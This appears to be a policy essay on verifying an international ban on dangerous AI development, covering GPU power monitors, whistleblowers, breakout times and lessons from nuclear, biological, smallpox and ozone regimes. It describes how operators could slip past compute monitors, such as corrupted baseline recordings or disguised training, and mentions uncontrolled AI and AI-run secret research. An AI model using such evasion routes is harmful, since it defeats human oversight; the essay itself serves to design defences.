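In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring gives false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported a first measurement that November. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by a single NVIDIA chip during permitted work, then built a monitor that raised an alarm when the current stopped resembling those recordings. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

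A perfect score in 188 attempts is still consistent with missing one or two in a hundred. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the observed rate, which is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before reacting. The test also used a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor.

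Kimpson also found a more worrying weakness, which is that the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble if the original recordings of permitted work were incomplete or corrupt. Inspectors could test the monitor with work they knew to be training, but this did not expose every fault. Two earlier studies he describes used software that had learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. The software was 97% to 98% accurate on ordinary cases, but in the worst case it detected only 43% of training that the operator had disguised in an unfamiliar way.

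These are still laboratory trials. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that physical inspections could begin at once but that most other methods needed years of research. They expected one device for existing chips to take less than two years to design and test. Harack estimated in 2025 that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues warned that violators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made much more progress.

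### Research and the people who do it

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on training, because much of the work needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations were developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

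But the small scale also limits what secret researchers can learn. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. They might then want to use a large data centre that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every training run there could look for undeclared methods. They could also test new models for improvements that the permitted computing and known algorithms do not explain. Neither check would catch a group that did everything on its own hidden chips.

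The best chance of finding such a group may be that one of its members reports it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it is 95%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. Real colleagues influence each other, and a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true figures could be much lower.

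Rewards and protection might make people more willing to report violations. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for contradictions in what they say. These methods need little preparation and could reveal almost any kind of violation, including tampering with the technical checks. But Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear, because it depends on who knows about the project and how well they keep it secret.

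If AI systems did most of the research, a secret project would be harder to detect because it would need fewer people, and chips might be the only thing left to find. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying a research ban.

### Independent layers and shared blind spots

No method is good enough alone, so most proposals combine several. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that each covers the holes in the others. If three independent checks each miss 30% of violations, all three will miss only

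0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

The calculation changes if the checks share a blind spot. Suppose 20% of violations happen at small hidden sites that none of the three checks can detect, and each check misses one in eight of the rest. Each check still misses 30% of violations overall, but together they now miss just over 20%, almost all at the hidden sites. A fourth check with the same blind spot would make hardly any difference.

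Satellite images and electricity records are both used to find large buildings that use a lot of power, so both could miss the same small project. A whistleblower programme would add more protection than a better satellite, because an informant can report a project whatever the size of its building. But a smaller project also has fewer people who might talk, so whistleblowing is not fully independent of the other two methods.

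Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each intended to be able to check compliance alone: chip features, network devices, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They also warn that a regime is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 40% in hidden ones, a determined government will build a hidden one and face a 40% chance of detection.

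Even those odds might deter the government from cheating, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must also consider the consequences of being exposed, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out. The odds are less reassuring if the government expects one success to give it lasting power over everyone else.

### How better algorithms shrink what inspectors must find

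If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it will be 243 times smaller after five years, or 7,776 times smaller if it falls sixfold each year. A limit on training compute therefore has to fall at the same pace to keep blocking models with that ability.

The MIRI draft would ban training at 10^24 operations. At the slower rate, a model that needs that many operations to train today would fall below the draft's monitored range in a little over four years. At the faster rate, it would take about two and a half years.

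Hidden sites would become harder to find even sooner. Satellites can reliably detect sites with at least 10,000 chips. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than that after about two years at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. More efficient chips would further shrink the building and its power supply.

These rates are illustrative, and any single rate is probably misleading. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Scher cites, found that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at small and large scales. An estimate based on the largest training runs may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a small secret project could improve, which is the rate that matters most to inspectors.

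A research ban is meant to slow the fall in the computing needed. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If five years of work at 10% of the effort produced as much progress as six months at full effort, the computing needed would fall 1.7-fold over those five years, compared with 243-fold without the ban. But nobody knows whether progress would slow in proportion to effort, and if AI systems could do the research themselves, far fewer people would have to break the law to continue it.

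Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known chips or the search for secret chip factories. Inspectors can still monitor a known chip when the danger threshold falls, and a secret chip factory would be much larger than the data centre it supplied, so easier to find. But lower limits bring many more sites under the rules, which makes even the easier tasks more expensive.

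Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably cannot permanently prevent a particular AI ability from spreading. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems while people prepare defences. A permanent ban would need verification methods that keep improving as the activity they must detect gets smaller.

### Breakout time

The breakout time for AI depends on how much computation the dangerous system needs and how many chips the violator has. The table extends the MIRI draft's estimate for 16 H100s to larger groups of chips, assuming that doubling the number of chips halves the time.

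| Number of H100s | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | just over a day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The table shows how quickly a large site could break a low limit. Real projects would be slower, because large groups of chips lose some efficiency and developers need time for preparation, failed attempts and testing. Not every run above a limit would produce something dangerous, either. Even small accounting errors matter, though. If inspectors can account for only 98% of the work done by 100,000 chips, the missing 2% could hide the work of 2,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 operations in about six days.

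Better algorithms shorten all these times. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, which would take 100 hidden chips 32 years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips would need about seven weeks after five years, or less than two days if the yearly improvement were sixfold.

Governments have to detect a violation, agree on what it means and act, all within the breakout time. In a monitored data centre, a sensor might raise an alarm within seconds, and inspectors might be able to cut the power soon after. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for such a site.

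A hidden project gives others much less time. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, and governments then need two months to confirm the discovery and stop the work. If the project lasts four months, the agencies have a 19% chance of discovering it in the first two, while it can still be stopped. If it lasts three years and two months, the chance of stopping it is about 98%. The same agencies could therefore protect very well against a slow project but poorly against a fast one.

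Two months may be optimistic. A suspicious power bill or a single informant would seldom justify an attack on another country. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, stricter checks, and finally a temporary pause or partial penalties. These steps reduce the risk of punishing an innocent state, but each one gives a guilty state more time. Governments could save some of that time by agreeing beforehand on how long a state has to answer and which chips it must switch off in the meantime.

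A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. Everyone would know at once, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would need only 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, and few international bodies reach and carry out a major decision that quickly. One remedy is to build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence. If the chips resisted tampering, a government that expelled the inspectors would lose most of its computing power. The chips' owners would then have to trust the inspectors not to withhold licences for other reasons, which is partly why Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any decision to withhold them.

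### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

States may reject a verification method even if it works. Baker and colleagues draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance also exposes secrets. An agreement requires enough openness for each state to be sure that its rival is complying, but not so much that either side learns things that would help it in a war. Where no level of openness meets both conditions, two governments may be unable to agree on limits that they both want.

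This problem is severe for AI because the most direct evidence, the model itself, is also the most valuable secret. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, although they could help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Trager's sniffer dog, which can signal that a bag is dangerous without revealing what else is inside, would avoid much of this conflict. The closest equivalent for AI is a computer that examines a company's models and records but releases only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Inspectors would run the test on a machine they control, and the company would control what leaves the building. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a limited version with the AI company Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, using security features in existing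 chips to run confidential safety tests. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets, a more hopeful view than Trager's in 2023.

Both sides also have to trust the monitoring devices. A device could contain a hidden function that steals data or fails to report one country's violations. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, with the device locking itself if their outputs differed. Each side would then need to trust only its own processor and the mechanism that compares the two. Alternatively, the rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Either approach would take time, so governments would need to begin before they had an agreement to enforce. *Near-Term Verification Methods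 for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing some of the methods on chip exports first.

Inspectors can check only the chips they have access to. To look for undeclared ones, they might have to enter a military base or an intelligence agency's computer centre, where they could learn secrets even if they found no violation. Limits on where they can go and what they can record would help, but a state hiding a violation would ask for the same limits as one protecting legitimate secrets. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, between detecting violations and protecting secrets, is therefore easiest to reduce in declared data centres and hardest in the search for hidden ones, where detection is also weakest.

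## How earlier regimes fared when failures were costly

No government has yet had to find a secret AI project under a treaty, so some of the closest evidence on how a regime for dangerous AI might perform comes from other efforts in which a single failure could be very costly. Governments have searched for secret nuclear weapons programmes for more than fifty years and have relied on a biological weapons ban that has no inspectors. In the 1970s, they tracked down the last cases of smallpox.

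### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 states that had at least explored acquiring nuclear weapons, 17 that started a weapons programme (another summary of the paper gives 16) and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. The one that no longer has them is South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal.

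The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1968, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea acquired them later. About one new nuclear state emerged every four years between 1945 and 1968, and one has emerged every 14 or 15 years since.

According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, more than a dozen countries were still considering or pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, a decade after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Almost all of them stopped. More recently, only Syria has considered building a weapon and only Iran has pursued one. In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary without blocking anyone.

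It is hard to tell how much of the later restraint the treaty caused, because the states least interested in the bomb were the most likely to join. For example, if 100 states could build one but 90 don't want to, those 90 might join a treaty while the other ten stay out. If five of those ten then build weapons, every member will have complied, even though the treaty didn't stop any state from building them.

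Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 studies found less proliferation among treaty members, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu did the most careful study in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join, then compared members with non-members that looked similar. They put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for a non-member and 1.14% for a member.

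A hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse that result. Such a difference is plausible, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to conceal it. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* examined a different treaty commitment, one that members make to the International Monetary Fund. Correcting for hidden motives removed most of the apparent effect, and the legal promise had little effect apart from the conditions that led states to make it.

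Other explanations for the small number of nuclear states don't depend on the treaty. Nicholas Miller emphasises American sanctions. Reviewers in a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, point out that the effect of sanctions is hard to observe because leaders who expect them may never start a weapons project. Jacques Hymans found that at least half of the weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitively failed, and he blames rulers who undermined their own scientists. Robichaud also points to the protection that the United States and the Soviet Union offered their allies. The treaty probably helped, but nobody can say how far a similar treaty would reproduce the nuclear regime's low failure rate.

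### How the nuclear failures happened

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* lists five treaty members that tried to cheat: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. That is about one a decade since the treaty took effect in 1970, counting only detected cases. No state has built a nuclear weapon while in the treaty and under inspection.

Nuclear inspectors often missed cheating. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that the IAEA had largely overlooked. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA nevertheless contribute mainly by revealing and documenting violations, because other governments accept the agency's findings as grounds for acting together.

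North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had three years of open warning but did not stop it, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and a war would have been terrible.

Iran is still a member, but the IAEA has lost track of Iran's most sensitive nuclear material. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. The stockpile's fate has been uncertain since the bombing. A second war began in February 2026, and in September the IAEA's board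 referred Iran to the UN Security Council. On 13 November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is not a finding that Iran had diverted any.

The agency has also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) explains that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later they still did not know exactly where the plant was. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but other governments also lost much of their information about what was left. An attack on a secret data centre could have the same result if the owners had already moved some of the chips.

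Iranian politicians have discussed following North Korea out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a debate in parliament. A Foreign Ministry spokesman later said that nobody had told the ministry of a decision to leave and that Iran still considered itself bound, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

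An Iranian exit might affect whether other states stay in the nonproliferation regime. *Signing Away the Bomb*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow, argues from archives and membership data that states join the regime when it looks effective, because they want assurance that others will comply too. If so, stricter rules can attract members instead of driving them away, but a visible failure may make members less willing to stay. The book's chapter *Enforcement* finds that violators that belong to more of the regime's agreements are less likely to face serious punishment. A leading member of an AI regime might benefit from the same leniency.

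The world survived these failures largely because building a bomb took years and because a finished bomb did nothing until someone decided to use it. North Korea joined eight other nuclear states and had reason to fear retaliation if it attacked. Neither protection would be reliable for AI. The threat of retaliation would not deter an AI system that nobody controlled. Ten thousand hidden H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, and inspectors have been shut out of the bombed Iranian sites for about four times that long. The companies that build frontier AI are also far more competent than the failed weapons projects that Hymans studied.

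### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gives nobody the right to inspect. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons work soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officials presented as a civilian drug-making enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

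In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about that explanation for more than a decade. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

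Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Many of the programme's employees did not know what their work was for, so the size of a secret AI project may also be a poor guide to how likely someone is to report it.

The convention has no inspections, so nobody can reliably count its failures. South Africa ran a much smaller programme in the 1980s while it was a member. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both governments deny.

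The known violations did not end in catastrophe, mainly because no state used the weapons in a major attack. Soviet leaders had a strong reason to hold back, since the United States could have replied with nuclear weapons. Luck mattered too. When a Soviet plant leaked anthrax in 1979, the wind carried the spores away from the centre of a city of more than a million people. Anthrax also rarely passes from one person to another, whereas a smallpox leak could have started an epidemic.

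A dangerous AI might be more like the leak than the stockpile. Soviet leaders could keep their weapons for years without using them, but an AI that its developers could not control might do harm as soon as they ran it, whatever they intended.

### Why the 2001 talks failed

Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. They began negotiating in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required each state to declare its relevant laboratories and factories every year and accept a limited number of visits to them. A state that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation.

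In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that further changes would not make it acceptable. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a country determined to cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a small plant can be cleaned before inspectors arrive. They also said that visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

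European allies thought imperfect checks were better than none. Other governments also objected, including several that wanted looser controls on exports of biological equipment. But the negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to end the talks. In December the United States also proposed closing the negotiating group, and the members had to suspend their review conference for a year.

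The United States complained that the inspections were both too weak and too intrusive. Both objections can be true, because a visit can reveal a company's methods and still miss a weapon. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which no level of openness both proves compliance and protects secrets.

AI inspectors would start in a better position as long as a frontier training run needs a large data centre, because 100,000 chips are harder to hide than a fermenter. If better algorithms let a dangerous project run on a few racks of chips, inspectors would face a problem much closer to the one negotiators failed to solve in 2001.

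### Smallpox

The smallpox campaign had to reach zero cases in every country, and it did. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its effort, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person known to have caught it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia who fell ill in October 1977.

The economist Scott Barrett uses smallpox in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) to explain what economists call a weakest-link good. With most shared problems, such as carbon emissions, a large effort by one country can make up for a small effort by another. With a weakest-link good, the country that does least determines the result for everyone:

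protection for all = the smallest effort made by any country

If every country but one eliminates smallpox, travellers from that country can carry it abroad again, so the others have to go on vaccinating.

This gives governments different incentives from those in an arms race, where a state may want to cheat even when it is sure that its rivals will comply. Suppose that eliminating smallpox costs each country 4, and that worldwide eradication is worth 10 to each because it can then stop vaccinating. If all the others succeed, a country gains 6 by doing its part. If even one fails, it loses 4 (ignoring the benefit of having less disease at home). Each country therefore wants to do its part only if it expects all the others to do theirs, and the main task is to reassure it that they will.

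A poor country with more urgent problems needs more than reassurance. If eradication is worth only 3 to it, it will not spend 4. But 20 rich countries could cover its entire cost for 0.2 each, and each would still have a net gain of 5.8. They have a selfish reason to pay, because they can't get the benefit unless the poor country takes part.

The United States had its last smallpox outbreak in 1949 but was still spending around $150 million a year on protection in the late 1960s. The whole eradication campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million, equal to about two years of that spending, and foreign donors paid roughly a third. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, even though its weapons scientists were working with the smallpox virus.

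Failures along the way were frequent but recoverable. In 1972 a pilgrim brought smallpox back to Yugoslavia, which had not had a case for decades. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government ended it by vaccinating about 18 million people. Smallpox was unusually easy to fight with vaccination because it had no animal host, nearly every patient developed a visible rash, and the vaccine worked even a few days after exposure.

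The last smallpox death came after the virus had stopped spreading naturally. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox from a strain held in a laboratory on the floor below. Nobody has established for certain how it reached her. She died in September, and Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself. Parker's mother also caught the disease but recovered. Health officials traced and vaccinated the family's contacts, and the virus spread no further.

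So a campaign that had eliminated smallpox from whole continents could still fail in one building in a rich country with good doctors. Laboratories then destroyed or handed over their samples until only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. But in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom near Washington, and tests showed that some still contained live virus. Four years later Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by post. Destroying every known sample would therefore no longer guarantee that smallpox could not return.

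Preventing a superintelligence is a similar weakest-link problem, because one careless country could undo the restraint of all the others. Rich states would have good reason to pay for regulators and secure data centres in poorer ones. Payment could solve the smallpox problem because hardly anyone wanted the disease. But the United States and China, the states most able to build a superintelligence, may both want one, and no donor could easily compensate them for giving it up. Superintelligence also has no equivalent of the rash that identified smallpox patients or the vaccine that stopped an outbreak.

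### What a clean record can prove

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite the failures of the non-proliferation regime. This record does not show that the yearly risk has been low. If the risk had been 1% in each of those 81 years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would have been 44%. It would have been 19% at a yearly risk of 2%, and about 5% at 3.6%.

The 81 years without nuclear use are therefore strong evidence only against a risk of about 4% a year or more. Keeping an agreement's 30-year risk to 1% would require an annual risk of 0.034%. At that level, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is 97%, only about twice the chance at 1% a year. The record therefore barely helps us distinguish a regime that is safe enough from one with about thirty times the acceptable risk.

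Close calls provide more information about nuclear risk than the absence of war does. Our World in Data, drawing largely on a list by the philosopher Toby Ord, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1945 when nuclear weapons came close to being used. If there were 13 and each had a 10% chance of leading to their use, the chance that at least one would do so was about 75%, compared with about 12% if each had a 1% chance. Historians disagree about how dangerous particular incidents were, and governments have probably kept others secret, but new evidence can help to resolve both uncertainties. An AI regime could collect such evidence from the start by recording every stopped attempt and every failed check.

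For risks that could kill everybody, the record may be even less informative, because nobody would be left to record a failure. If 1,000 worlds each faced a 3% risk of extinction every year, about 87 would survive for 80 years, and historians in all of them would find no catastrophe in their past. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, about 923 would survive with the same record. Some philosophers say survivors should conclude that they probably live in a safer world, since more people survive in those. Others reply that survivors could not have observed anything else, so they can learn little from their survival. The dispute matters more for loss of control over a superintelligence than for nuclear war, which would probably leave some people alive.

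People also tend to model new regimes on past successes. Smallpox is the only human disease that governments have eradicated, though they have tried to eradicate others. The WHO launched a campaign against malaria in 1955 and gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. Governments began another against polio in 1988 and planned to finish by 2000, but the virus was still circulating in 2025.

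## How agreements are extended after they begin

Most regimes have to change their goals after they begin, because the founders could not agree on enough or did not foresee every danger. The smallpox campaign, which kept the same goal throughout, was an exception. Nuclear safeguards and the treaty that protects the ozone layer both became much stricter than what governments had first accepted. The nuclear reform took six years to write, and dozens of states still have not adopted it. The ozone treaty's members moved from agreeing to halve the main chemicals to agreeing to eliminate them in under three years, and every country now belongs. An AI agreement that began modestly would have to tighten at least as quickly as the ozone treaty did.

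### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

Under the standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, a state declared its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors checked that none had gone missing. They normally visited only agreed places within declared sites. In Iraq, they went to the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found nothing wrong.

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council allowed inspectors to go almost anywhere in Iraq. They discovered that thousands of Iraqis had been working on ways to enrich uranium, some of them at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had never entered. American intelligence helped the inspectors find the equipment. That June, they photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

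In 1995 inspectors learned that Iraq had also planned to use the uranium they knew about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started preparing to turn its declared reactor fuel into a bomb within months, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors had missed the hidden material, and they might also have been too slow to stop Iraq from diverting the material they were monitoring.

The agency began with reforms that needed no new treaty. In early 1992 its board of 35 governments confirmed that inspectors could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, which existing agreements already allowed. It also asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. The agency started using information from national intelligence services, under the confidentiality rules that Trager and colleagues cite as a precedent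 for AI.

North Korea soon tested the new approach. Samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and American satellite pictures showed two sites that seemed to hold the resulting waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended this first withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. The agency has not since demanded a special inspection against a state's wishes.

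The agency's staff then began Programme 93+2, named for a plan to finish in two years, though it took four. The staff separated the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as wiping surfaces at declared sites to look for traces of enriched uranium, from those that needed each state's consent. The second group became the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

According to NTI (2021), an American nuclear security organisation, a state that accepts the protocol must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, as well as its nuclear material. It must also give inspectors visas that last at least a year, so that it cannot use paperwork to delay a visit. Inspectors can normally ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice. A government could still hide a plant, but it would have to keep many more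 declarations consistent with its false account.

### How much material, and how soon

The agency had set detection goals in the 1970s based on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is almost ready for a weapon, within three months if it is plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a bomb.

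Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. The goals are also hard to meet at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals. In Iran, they have been unable to meet the goals for the most sensitive material, including the one-month goal for the country's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In June 2026, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that nobody had accounted for that uranium in a year (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)).

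The MIRI team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains something very like a timeliness goal. A group of 1,000 H100 chips could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days, and the timetable has governments register such groups by day 10. A group of 100 chips could reach the limit in 117 days, and the registration deadline is day 100. For 16 chips, both figures are about two years, although the main text gives governments only 120 days to register every group that large.

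But the nuclear goals have lasted for decades because eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in the 1970s. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 117 days for 100 chips would shrink to 39 days after one year and about four days after three. An AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its definition of a significant quantity to give the same protection.

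### Which states accepted the protocol

The Additional Protocol binds only the states that adopt it, and some have taken much longer than others to bring it into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* records that Australia signed in September 1997 and brought its protocol into force within three months. Armenia signed the same month but took almost seven years. Algeria signed in 2018 and had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024.

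According to the IAEA, the protocol was in force in 144 states by 30 June 2025, and 138 of them also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a country's nuclear material. El Balad's news report on the agency's findings for all of 2025, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, also gives 138, out of 182 states with comprehensive agreements. So 28 years after the board approved the text, the protocol was in force in about three-quarters of the states with comprehensive agreements.

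Some of the rest have little or no nuclear industry and have been slow. Others have refused on principle. Brazil says the nuclear powers should first make progress on disarmament, and it also wants to protect its enrichment technology. Egypt objects to stricter duties while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had not signed by the end of 2024 either. Iran signed in 2003 and has twice applied the protocol and then stopped. In June 2026 the four governments complained that Iran ignores resolutions of the Security Council and the agency's board that tell it to start again.

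In 2025, inspectors concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states with the protocol in force, and they were still looking for undeclared activity in the other 63. In states without the protocol, inspectors can vouch only for what those states have declared, as in Iraq before 1991. The reform therefore did least in some of the countries that other governments most want checked for undeclared activity.

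### How the ozone treaty tightened

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments met in Vienna in March 1985 and agreed to do research and cooperate, but they did not commit to cutting CFCs.

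Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted this ozone hole, and scientists had not yet proved its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The first commitments were modest, with richer countries agreeing to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s.

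By early 1988 scientists had strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible for ozone loss. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed in London to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Members have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica in the 2060s.

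The treaty provides two legal routes for changes like these. Members can use the first, an "adjustment", to speed up the cuts to a chemical already on the list. This requires six months' notice. Members have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the richer and most of the developing members voting. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notification, even one that opposed it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

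Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. In 2016, the members agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a popular replacement for CFCs, which were already controlled. Hydrofluorocarbons do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. The United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

Substitutes made the early cuts in CFCs affordable. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Spray cans could use other propellants almost immediately. Many electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or redesign them to need no cleaning. Companies that could sell replacements had less reason to fight the ban and some reason to want it applied to their competitors.

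The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries a ten-year grace period and, from 1991, financial help. Its Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, and richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

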